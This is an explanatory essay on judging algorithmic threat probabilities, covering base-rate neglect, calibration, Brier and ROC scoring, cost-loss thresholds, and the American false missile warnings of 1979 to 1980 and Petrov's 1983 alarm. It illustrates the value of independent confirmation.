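# Algorithmic Threat Probabilities in Crisis Decisions: Calibration, Base Rates and Checks Before Acting

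## What a threat probability claims and how it is scored

A threat probability is a stated chance that a specified hostile or violent event will happen within a specified time, such as a 5% chance that one country's troops will cross another's border before the end of the month. Governments, armies and aid agencies use computer systems to produce these numbers. Some systems process radar and satellite readings to estimate whether missiles are on their way. Others are statistical models that use economic and political records to estimate the chance of civil war or state collapse. Lately, officials and researchers have also been asking language models for this kind of estimate. People act on the numbers by dispersing bombers, moving food stocks or evacuating an embassy.

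Threat probabilities are hard to check because wars and attacks are rare. A weather service can check its rain forecasts every day, but a ministry told that the probability of war is 5% may wait decades before enough wars have happened to show whether that figure was reliable. Most of the tools for judging threat probabilities therefore come from meteorology, medicine and the psychology of judgement, where outcomes are plentiful.

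### Event, place and deadline

A complete threat probability specifies an event, a place and a deadline. People most often leave out the deadline, but the number can't be interpreted without it. For example, someone who believes an attack has a steady chance of 1 in 1,000 each week could also give its probability as about 5% within a year or about 65% within twenty years.

The event needs a rule for deciding afterwards whether it happened. An early model is the rule that Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps used for his 1884 tornado forecasts (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Each forecast covered one of 18 districts, usually for eight hours, and Finley counted a tornado forecast as correct only if one or more funnel-shaped clouds passed clearly inside the district during that period. He admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few, so some of his recorded false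 alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. Anyone forecasting "hostile action" in a border province likewise needs to settle whether a drone that strays across the border counts, who decides, and from what reports.

Risk indexes, rankings and classifiers' confidence scores can all be mistaken for threat probabilities. A risk index combines several indicators on a scale its makers choose, so a country at 80 does not have an 80% chance of anything, and need not be twice as dangerous as a country at 40. A ranking gives only an order, so the country at the top might have a 40% chance of war or a 2% chance. A classifier's confidence score is the hardest to tell apart from a probability. It is the number between 0 and 1 that a pattern-recognition program attaches to a label such as "attack". *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) notes that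 "confidence scores" is also a common name for probability forecasts themselves. But a score of 0.9 should be called a probability only after somebody has checked that attacks followed in about 90% of the cases with that score.

### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose a warning system monitors a border where an attack comes in 1 week out of 1,000. That figure is the base rate, which is how often the event happens in comparable situations, before anyone considers the details of the case. Statisticians call the set of comparable situations the reference class, and choosing it is a matter of judgement. The system's hit rate, the share of real attacks for which it gives a warning, is 99%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of quiet weeks in which it gives a warning, is 1%. If the alarm sounds this week, how likely is an attack?

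Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs such updates, is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the threat is real divided by its probability if the threat is not real. Here it is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. The odds of a real threat before the alarm are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 99 gives odds of 99 to 999 after the alarm, which is a probability of 99 / (99 + 999), or about 9%.

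Counting weeks gives the same result. In 100,000 weeks there are 100 attacks, and the system catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 weeks are quiet, and the system raises false alarms in 1% of them, or 999. So 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or 9%, a share that statisticians call the positive predictive value. The arithmetic also applies outside war. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* uses the same three figures for a rare disease and a very accurate test.

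The alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of an attack ninetyfold, from 0.1% to 9%. But an attack remains unlikely even after an alarm. A duty officer at that border would hear an alarm about once every 21 months, while an attack would come about once in 19 years.

Improving the hit rate changes the result much less than cutting false alarms or starting from a higher base rate. A hit rate of 100% raises the probability of a real threat only from 9% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises it to about 50%. With a base rate of 1 week in 10, which might be right during a shooting war, the probability is 92%. A second alarm of the same quality would raise the original 9% to about 91%, provided that its errors are independent of the first system's. Two displays fed by the same faulty computer don't meet that condition, so they count as one alarm.

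### Base-rate neglect

Many people who hear that the system is "99% accurate" would put the chance of an attack at 99%. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, which means judging a probability from the evidence in the case while ignoring how rare the event is.

In the best-known demonstration, from 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked physicians about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false-alarm rate of 5%. They asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease. The answer is about 2%, assuming that the test catches every real case. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the physicians gave this answer, while 45% answered 95%. Those who answered 95% had confused the chance that a healthy person tests negative with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. Science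 News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* describes a later repeat in which 6 of 25 attending physicians answered correctly and 95% was again the most common answer.

*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) used a cleverer design. It told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. However informative a description is, its likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels when their odds are compared. The odds in the group told of 70 engineers should therefore be (70/30) / (30/70), or 5.44, times those in the other group. The average answers were 55% in that group and 50% in the other, so the odds differed by a factor of about 1.2.

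With no description, the same people correctly answered 70% and 30%. They then read a sketch of "Dick", a man of high ability, married, childless and popular with his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky had written it to contain no clue to his profession, yet the median answer in both groups was 50%, less accurate than their answers with no description. The equivalent in a crisis is an intercepted message that would be about as likely in a quiet week as before an attack. Its likelihood ratio is about 1, so it should leave a 0.1% chance of attack at about 0.1%, however alarming it sounds.

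"Neglect" is probably too strong a word for what most people do. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, reran the question with one of the original descriptions, and the average answers were 52% in the low-engineer version and 68% in the high one. The odds differ by a factor of about 1.9, which is well below 5.44 but enough to show that people gave the base rate some weight. Johnson and Tubau point out that some people make the opposite error and answer with the base rate alone. The form of the question also matters. When Cosmides and Tooby restated the disease problem in counts of people, 72% of their subjects solved it. A staff officer who asks "How many alarms like this one have there been, and how many were real?" therefore gives people a much better chance of answering correctly than one who asks for a percentage.

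Software can produce the same error. Attacks are so rare that developers often train a classifier on a sample in which half the cases are attacks, which builds prior odds of 1 to 1 into its output. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 then gives a probability of 99%, when the correct figure for the real border is 9%. Unless someone later corrects for the true base rate, every probability from the system will be too high.

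### Calibration and discrimination

A good set of probabilities has two properties, calibration and discrimination, and a model can have either without the other. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. They discriminate when they are higher for cases where the event happens than for cases where it does not.

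The table uses an invented record of 1,000 weeks with 100 attacks. That is far more attacks than any real border would see, but it keeps the fractions readable. The AUC measures discrimination and ranges from 0.5 (none) to 1 (perfect). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an attack counts as 1 and a quiet week as 0, so lower scores are better.

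| Model | Stated probabilities | Attacks that followed | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% in all 1,000 weeks | 100 (10%) | Yes | No | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Inflated | 90% in 200 weeks, 30% in 800 weeks | 100 (50%) after the 90% forecasts, none after the 30% forecasts | No | Yes | 0.94 | 0.154 |
| Corrected | 50% in 200 weeks, 0% in 800 weeks | 100 (50%) after the 50% forecasts, none after the 0% forecasts | Yes | Yes | 0.94 | 0.050 |

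The constant model is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which week to worry about. The inflated model sorts the weeks very well, but the event occurs in only half the weeks it rates at 90%. The corrected model is the inflated one with each of its two outputs replaced by how often the event followed that output. Statisticians call this recalibration, and it often takes little effort when there are many past outcomes to use.

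AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from signal detection. To draw the curve, an analyst chooses a threshold for turning probabilities into alarms, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, and repeats this for every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen week with an attack had a higher probability than a randomly chosen week without one, with ties counting half.

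The ROC curve depends only on the order of the forecasts. Dividing every probability by ten, or squaring them all, keeps that order and leaves the curve unchanged. A high AUC therefore carries no information about calibration, and the inflated and corrected models in the table share an AUC of 0.94. Dimitriadis and colleagues state formally that the curve is invariant under any strictly increasing transformation of the forecasts. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes the ROC curve as showing "potential predictive ability", the ability that the forecasts would have after perfect recalibration. A buyer can't infer from a vendor's AUC of 0.94 whether events the model rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time.

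The AUC also leaves out the base rate, and this omission matters more the rarer the event. The hit rate is calculated only from attack weeks and the false-alarm rate only from quiet weeks, so neither depends on how common attacks are. The border system, with its 99% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate, has a near-perfect AUC of 0.99, but 91% of its alarms are false.

### The Brier score and what it contains

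In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a score designed so that forecasters could not game it. He thought most scoring schemes tempted forecasters to state something other than what they believed. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* and states *x*. In the modern version of Brier's score for a yes-or-no event, his expected score is *p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *x* equals *p*. If he believes the chance is 10%, his expected score is 0.09 if he states 10%, 0.10 if he rounds down to zero, and 0.25 if he hedges at 50%. Brier's original score is twice as large, running from 0 to 2, because he summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain.

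A single average hides the reason for a bad score. In 1973 Allan Murphy, the same meteorologist who later told Finley's story, found a way to take it apart, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

*Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty*

To compute the parts, group the forecasts by the probability stated.

- Reliability is the squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency that followed it, averaged over all forecasts. It measures miscalibration, so despite its name a large value is bad.
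- Resolution is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way. It measures discrimination, and large is good.
- Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends on the world and not at all on the forecaster.

For the inflated model in the table, reliability is 0.104, resolution 0.040 and uncertainty 0.090, which gives a score of 0.154. Recalibration removes the 0.104 and leaves 0.050. The constant model, which forecasts the base rate every week, has zero for both reliability and resolution, so its score is the uncertainty of 0.090. Without recalibration, the inflated model scores worse than the constant model, even though its forecasts provide a good deal of information about which weeks are dangerous.

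Uncertainty also explains why a Brier score on its own is meaningless for rare events. With one attack in 1,000 weeks, a model that always gives 0% scores 0.001, which looks excellent. The score needs a comparison, usually with a constant forecast of the base rate, but Siegert argues that even this is often too easy to beat. Where the past has trends or persistence, a forecast that carries them forward is a fairer comparison. He tried both on forecasts of European summer temperature, using a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 measured against the long-run average, but only 0.043 against a simple projection from the previous year, so nearly half of the apparent skill came from the weakness of the first comparison. Wars also persist from one month to the next, so giving high probabilities to places already at war takes little skill.

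Researchers disagree about how heavily to penalize a forecast of 0% when the event then happens. The Brier score gives a penalty of 1, which has little effect on a long average. The logarithmic score, its main rival, gives an infinite penalty. In a comparison of solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues discuss, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193, where lower is better) but an infinite logarithmic score. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable to take small differences between small probabilities so seriously. He is surely right when the stakes are low, but a decision about a possible nuclear attack may depend on whether the probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, a difference that barely changes the Brier score.

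A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting the observed frequency of the event against the stated probability. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. Brier published the same comparison as a table for 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell after 7% of the forecasts below 20% and after 50% of the forecasts of 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones but was far too confident of rain, so his curve would fall below the diagonal at high probabilities.

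To draw such a diagram, analysts usually group the forecasts into bins, such as all those between 20% and 30%, and the number of bins can change the curve. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), an earlier paper with the same main title as the one by Dimitriadis and colleagues, shows this by plotting one set of rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and proposes a method that picks the bins automatically. No method can make up for a lack of events, though. At one attack per 1,000 weeks, ten attacks on a single border would take about 190 years. Developers get around this by pooling data from many countries and decades, but the resulting calibration holds for the pool, and applying it to the one country in today's crisis assumes that it holds there too.

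### Finley's tornadoes

The simplest score of all is the percentage of forecasts that turn out right, and for rare events it is close to useless. Finley's results are the standard example. Murphy pools them into one table:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%, with 28 correct forecasts of "tornado" and 2,680 of "no tornado". Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Finley's method gave a correct "no tornado" the same weight as a correct "tornado", although almost every district had no tornado in almost every period.

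Finley's forecasts showed skill. He correctly forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes, a hit rate of 55%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, so his tornado forecasts had a likelihood ratio of 21. With a base rate of 51 in 2,803, Bayes' rule gives a 28% chance of a tornado when he forecast one, which is the share of his alarms that were real. A person who made 100 tornado forecasts at random would have hit about two. By this measure Finley's forecasts were worth having, although they were less accurate than always forecasting "no tornado", which would have been right 98.2% of the time but warned nobody.

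Within months, Gilbert and others proposed better scores, but these gave very different results on the same data. Gilbert's score, which subtracts the hits expected by chance, is 0.216, the philosopher C. S. Peirce's is 0.523, and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle's is 0.142. A perfect forecaster gets 1 on all three. Peirce's score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so when quiet cases vastly outnumber events, it stays close to the hit rate even if there are a great many false alarms.

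Even specialists can misread an odds ratio. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm as roughly 45 to 1. The table shows that they were 28 to 72. The 45 is an odds ratio, which means the odds of a tornado were 45 times as high after a tornado forecast as after a forecast of none. The table's four counts show that the forecasts carried a lot of information, even though most of the tornado forecasts were false alarms.

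### When to act

Peirce's paper also contained a formula for the average profit from a forecast, which Murphy thinks may be the first analysis of what forecasts are worth in money. The standard version today is the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. Protection costs *C* whether or not the event comes. If it comes and nobody has acted, the loss is *L*. Doing nothing therefore costs *p* × *L* on average, and acting is cheaper whenever

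*p > C / L*

When protection would prevent only part of the loss, *L* is the part it would prevent. The rule is to act when the probability exceeds the cost of action divided by *L*. If evacuating an office costs 1 million and would avoid a loss of 20 million, the threshold is 5%, so the 9% alarm at the border justifies evacuation. If evacuation costs 2 million, the threshold rises to 10% and the same alarm is no longer enough. An unlikely threat can therefore justify action, and 50% is not a special threshold.

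The rule also shows how good an alarm must be to be useful. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives that acting on alarms beats never acting only if the likelihood ratio exceeds [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *s*) / *s*], where *s* is the base rate and *r* is the cost-loss ratio. With one attack in 1,000 weeks and a cost-loss ratio of one tenth, the alarm needs a likelihood ratio above 111. The border system's ratio is 99, so it falls short. With one attack in 10,000 weeks, the threshold would be 1,111.

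This approach minimises the average loss, but some users have other aims. In an example of Stephenson's with a base rate of 1 in 30, the average loss is lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%. A user who mainly wants to limit total losses in the worst 1% of months does best at a rate of 23%, which means taking many more unnecessary precautions.

The simple rule depends on several assumptions, most of which are harder to meet in a crisis. The probability must be calibrated for its comparison with *C / L* to be useful. Costs and losses must share a unit, which is difficult when the cost is in money and the loss is in lives. Stephenson's version also assumes that the base rate is constant and events are independent. Because the rule works best on average, it assumes many decisions. It also ignores how false alarms affect the people who must respond. Roulston and Smith (2004) modeled users as less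 willing to comply as false alarms accumulate, and found that a warning threshold above the cost-loss ratio can then give better results.

When an action is irreversible, waiting has a value that the threshold rule leaves out. Suppose that acting costs 10, the loss from an attack is 100 and the probability of an attack is 20%, twice the threshold. By tomorrow, reconnaissance will settle whether the attack is real. If there is a 5% chance that the attack comes before then and a 15% chance that it comes later, waiting has an expected cost of 0.05 × 100 + 0.15 × 10 = 6.5, compared with 10 for acting now. If the chances are 10% and 10%, waiting costs 11 and it is better to act now. But if the government could call off the action tomorrow and recover 8 of the 10 if no attack was coming, acting now would cost 3.6 on average, less than waiting in either case. The threshold for a reversible step,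 such as putting crews on standby, should therefore be much lower than for an irreversible one.

The rule fails when acting can provoke the threat, because the government then needs to know both the chance of attack if it acts and the chance if it does not. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack that would cause a loss of 100, and mobilising would add a loss of 3 but halve the damage from an attack. If mobilising does not change the chance of attack, it lowers the expected loss from 10 to 8. If it alarms the other side and raises the chance to 20%, the expected loss rises to 13. A pre-emptive strike is the extreme case, because it makes war certain. If a war causes a loss of 100 when the enemy starts it and 70 when the government does, striking first lowers the expected loss only if the chance that the enemy would otherwise attack is above 70%, which is far higher than a 9% alarm. Most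 models estimate a single probability from past cases in which governments responded in different ways, and do not separate the two chances.

Acting on a warning also makes it harder to score. If a government mobilises on a warning of 40% and no attack comes, the alarm may have been false or the mobilisation may have deterred the attacker, so nobody can confidently include that week in the reliability diagram.

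## False missile-attack warnings, 1979 to 1983

Missile warning is an extreme case of the base-rate problem. No country has launched a nuclear missile attack, so every report of one has been false, and the officers who receive such a report have only minutes to judge it. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best documented, because two senators, congressional auditors and the Pentagon investigated them. The Soviet Union had a famous false alarm in 1983.

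### The American warning system

NORAD, a joint command of the United States and Canada, ran the missile-warning system from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Satellites watched for the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe this use of two physical effects as a critical design feature and an important cross-check on ambiguous data. The cross-check takes time because the radars facing an intercontinental missile detect it several minutes after the satellites do. Such a missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile launched from a submarine can arrive sooner.

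NORAD's computers turned the readings into missile counts and sent these to three other command posts, one belonging to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, one in the Pentagon, and one at a reserve site in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to those posts.

When a reading looked odd, the four posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

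Hart and Goldwater reported 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 78 about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980, there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Conferences averaged about seven a day over the 18 months, mostly because the satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch and other heat sources can look like a rocket motor. Of the 147 possible threats, four led to a threat assessment conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, puts that alarm below the threshold for one.

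### The exercise of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display and on screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. It showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. A Pentagon officer convened a threat assessment conference, and ten fighters took off. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without him aboard.

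Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a report included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw evidence incompatible with a real mass attack. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display had more than 200 on their way. The conference judged the threat false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

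The sensors had detected no attack, which showed that the warning was false. The attack pattern would have been a poor guide, because the people who write exercises try to make them realistic. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes the pattern as unmistakably that of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and missiles. The warning appeared at all four command posts because their screens were all showing the output of one computer system. The same paper points out that, because it appeared at all four, the warning did not look like a local fault.

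The alarm occurred while NORAD was testing its computers with attack-simulation software, which somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests and been refused for lack of funds. GAO reports that it got a separate $16 million test site after the alarm.

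Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces raised their alert. Brown told Carter that none had, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews were put on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown's report dates from the same month as the alarm, but he had an interest in reassuring the president.

The date of the best-known story from these years, told in the memoirs of Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, is similarly uncertain. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at 3 a.m. to a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then a second call reporting 2,200. He was one minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits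 the 1979 date, but 2,200 is the kind of number that the June 1980 fault produced.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where the staff saw no launches. SAC's duty controller still ordered the alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Soon the Pentagon's screens showed an attack too. An official account published by the National Security Archive describes a count of 200, followed by 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed.

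Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The officers gave three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper in the National Security Archive, adds that the reserve command post showed no attack at all.

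The cause was a chip costing 46 cents. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The failing chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, which produced counts such as 2, 200 and 220. The chip was in the equipment that sent the messages, and NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending, so SAC's displays could show an attack while NORAD's showed none.

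On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and false missile warnings appeared again at SAC and the Pentagon. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. In July Brown told a surprised Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in later tests.

NORAD then changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added a display of everything it sent out. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. SAC changed those orders so that, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors.

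### Petrov's alarm of 26 September 1983

The evidence on the Soviet alarm is thinner and comes largely from later interviews with the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. In his account, a new satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. He had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the system. Ground radars never confirmed a launch. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had registered on the satellite's sensors as rocket exhaust.

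Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles was sensible, but it worked only because the false alarm happened to show just a few. A similar fault that showed 1,400 missiles, as the exercise at NORAD did, would have passed his test. The radar check would have exposed either error, but only after real missiles would have had time to come into the radars' view.

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) probably overstates Petrov's role in claiming that only he, the officer who doubted the warning, stopped a Soviet launch. His job was to report an attack. His superiors would decide whether to retaliate, and they might have waited for radar evidence. However, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) concluded that Soviet leaders thought an American first strike was becoming more likely, so a confirmed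 warning would have reached people inclined to believe it.

### Independent and shared-source confirmation

Suppose that a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year and that a real attack comes once in 500 years. If the system detects every attack, it will produce on average 500 false alarms and one real alarm over 500 years. By Bayes' rule, an alarm therefore has a 1 in 501 chance of being real, or about 0.2%.

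The table assumes that a second source, an independent sensor, gives a false confirmation once in 1,000 times and confirms every real attack, except in the last row, where it misses 1 in 100.

| What the second source shows | False alarms remaining in 500 years | Real attacks remaining | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second source | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| A second display of the same data agrees | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
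| An independent sensor agrees | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| A sensor that shares 1% of the first system's errors agrees | 5.5 | 1 | 15% |
| An independent sensor shows nothing | 499.5 | 0.01 | 0.002% |

The four screens of November 1979 all showed data from the same source, so they were no better evidence of an attack than one screen. The random fault of June 1980 was in a sense luckier, because it put different numbers on different screens, which revealed the error.

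The fourth row is more realistic than the third because two sensors may share a power supply, a software library or a technician. If 1 in 100 of the first sensor's errors also affects the second, the chance of a real attack falls from 67% to 15%. Engineers can fairly quickly measure how often each sensor errs, but they need far more data to find out how often both err together.

The last row describes the American alarms, in which a working sensor that should have detected an attack detected nothing. This cut the chance of a real attack to about 1 in 50,000. Officers must first establish that the sensor is working, as Brown did in his report, because a broken sensor also detects nothing.

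An independent sensor can correct only errors about what it measures. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon reported a submarine-launched missile that would land off the coast, but the object was a rocket body falling out of orbit. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo by Brzezinski's military assistant, records that the radar reported this "with high confidence". Like a classifier's confidence score, that label was not a probability of attack.

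In March 1980, Soviet forces launched real missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of their training, and one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second sensor would have correctly confirmed the launch without showing where the missile was going. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

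Several reports can also come from one source. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* applies the lesson of 1979 to military exercises that use artificial intelligence. In its hypothetical example, one AI assistant summarizes an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label is lost along the way, and an officer receives three reports that agree because they all derive from the same invented strike. He needs to trace each report to its source, because the number of reports is very little evidence that a strike happened.

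### What the record cannot measure

NORAD can measure its false-alarm rate by counting false alarms, but it can't measure its hit rate because there has been no attack to detect. Test launches like those of March 1980 show that the sensors can detect a few missiles in peacetime, but not how the whole system would perform against a mass attack by an enemy who was also trying to blind it.

After June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to compare two sources before sending crews to their planes. The change must have prevented some needless alerts, but it may also have used up time that the bombers would need in a real attack. Only the first effect will appear in the statistics. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers, who had been quick to recognise bad data, could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of an error.

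When an event has never happened, statisticians can still put a limit on how likely it is. If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still leave at least a 5% chance of seeing none is the solution of

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

which is approximately *p* = 3 / *n*. This is the rule of three: after no events in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the probability is about 3 / *n*.

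In about 1960, the Soviet Union first had missiles that could reach the United States. There has been no attack in the 66 years since, which puts an upper bound on the yearly rate of attack of 3 / 66, or 4.5%. The assumed rate of once in 500 years, or 0.2% a year, is well below that limit, but a rate twenty times as high would also be below it. At 4.5% a year, a single alarm would have about a 4% chance of being real. This calculation assumes that every year carried the same risk, which is plainly untrue of a period that includes the Cuban missile crisis.

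None of the 147 possible threats in Hart and Goldwater's counts led to a nuclear launch, so the same rule puts the upper bound on the chance of a launch at about 2% per incident. But officers settled most of those incidents at the lowest level. GAO lists only five alarms serious enough for a threat assessment conference. The rule's approximation is too rough for so few trials, and the exact upper bound is 45%. Five alarms without a launch are therefore compatible with safeguards that would fail almost half the time, although they don't show that the safeguards were that unreliable.

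### From false alarms to the risk of war

Researchers have tried to use this record to estimate the probability of inadvertent nuclear war, meaning a war that a government starts because it wrongly believes it is under attack. In an early attempt in the 1980s, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott concentrated on false alarms during a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, combined separate estimates of how often crises occur, how often serious false alarms occur and how likely leaders are to launch in response. They assumed that events such as false alarms occur at random at a given average rate.

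A simple version of this approach multiplies three numbers: serious false alarms per year, the share that officers fail to resolve in time, and the chance that leaders then launch. With one alarm a year, 1 in 100 unresolved and a 1 in 10 chance of launch, the risk is 1 in 1,000 per year. If 1 in 10 goes unresolved and leaders launch half the time, the risk is 1 in 20 per year. The historical record is some evidence against the 1 in 20 figure, which would have left only a 13% chance of getting through forty years without a war. But it barely helps distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. Only the number of alarms comes from counting, and the other two inputs are judgements about situations that have never arisen.

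The assumption that alarms arrive at random is also doubtful. NORAD caused the alarm of 6 June 1980 by investigating the one of 3 June, so the two were not independent. A 30-day crisis would have about an 8% chance of including a serious alarm if they occurred once a year, and roughly a 40% chance if they occurred as often as in the eight months from October 1979 to June 1980.

A crisis also makes each alarm more likely to be real, so officers would be right to take it more seriously. If the chance of an attack during a crisis month is 1% and false alarms continue at one a year, an alarm that month has about an 11% chance of being real, compared with 0.2% on average. It would still be false about nine times out of ten, and the officers would have the least time and patience to check.

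### Did the safeguards work?

Brown thought the events of November 1979 were reassuring on the whole, because people at every level had acted responsibly and the "systems worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater reached much the same verdict on June 1980, concluding that people had recognised the machines' false information and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. They also defended the order to start the bombers' engines as prudent. This defence is strong, because starting engines does little harm and is easy to reverse, so it can make sense even when the chance of attack is only 0.2%. A retaliatory launch could not be reversed, and even at the 67% probability that follows independent confirmation, it would carry a one in three chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

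The claim that the faults were under control is weaker. In the report that Odom and colleagues forwarded, Brown had assured Carter that new rules on connecting test computers had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. Four months later, test data entered the system as real data on two successive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March a radar's computer processed a simulated target as real, and that on 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Officers caught both errors at the lowest level of conference, and they had given everyone involved in the 6 March test 72 hours' notice. The human check worked again, but such errors had recurred despite Brown's assurance. On 14 March NORAD's commander nevertheless wrote that stringent safeguards would prevent a repeat of the November alarm.

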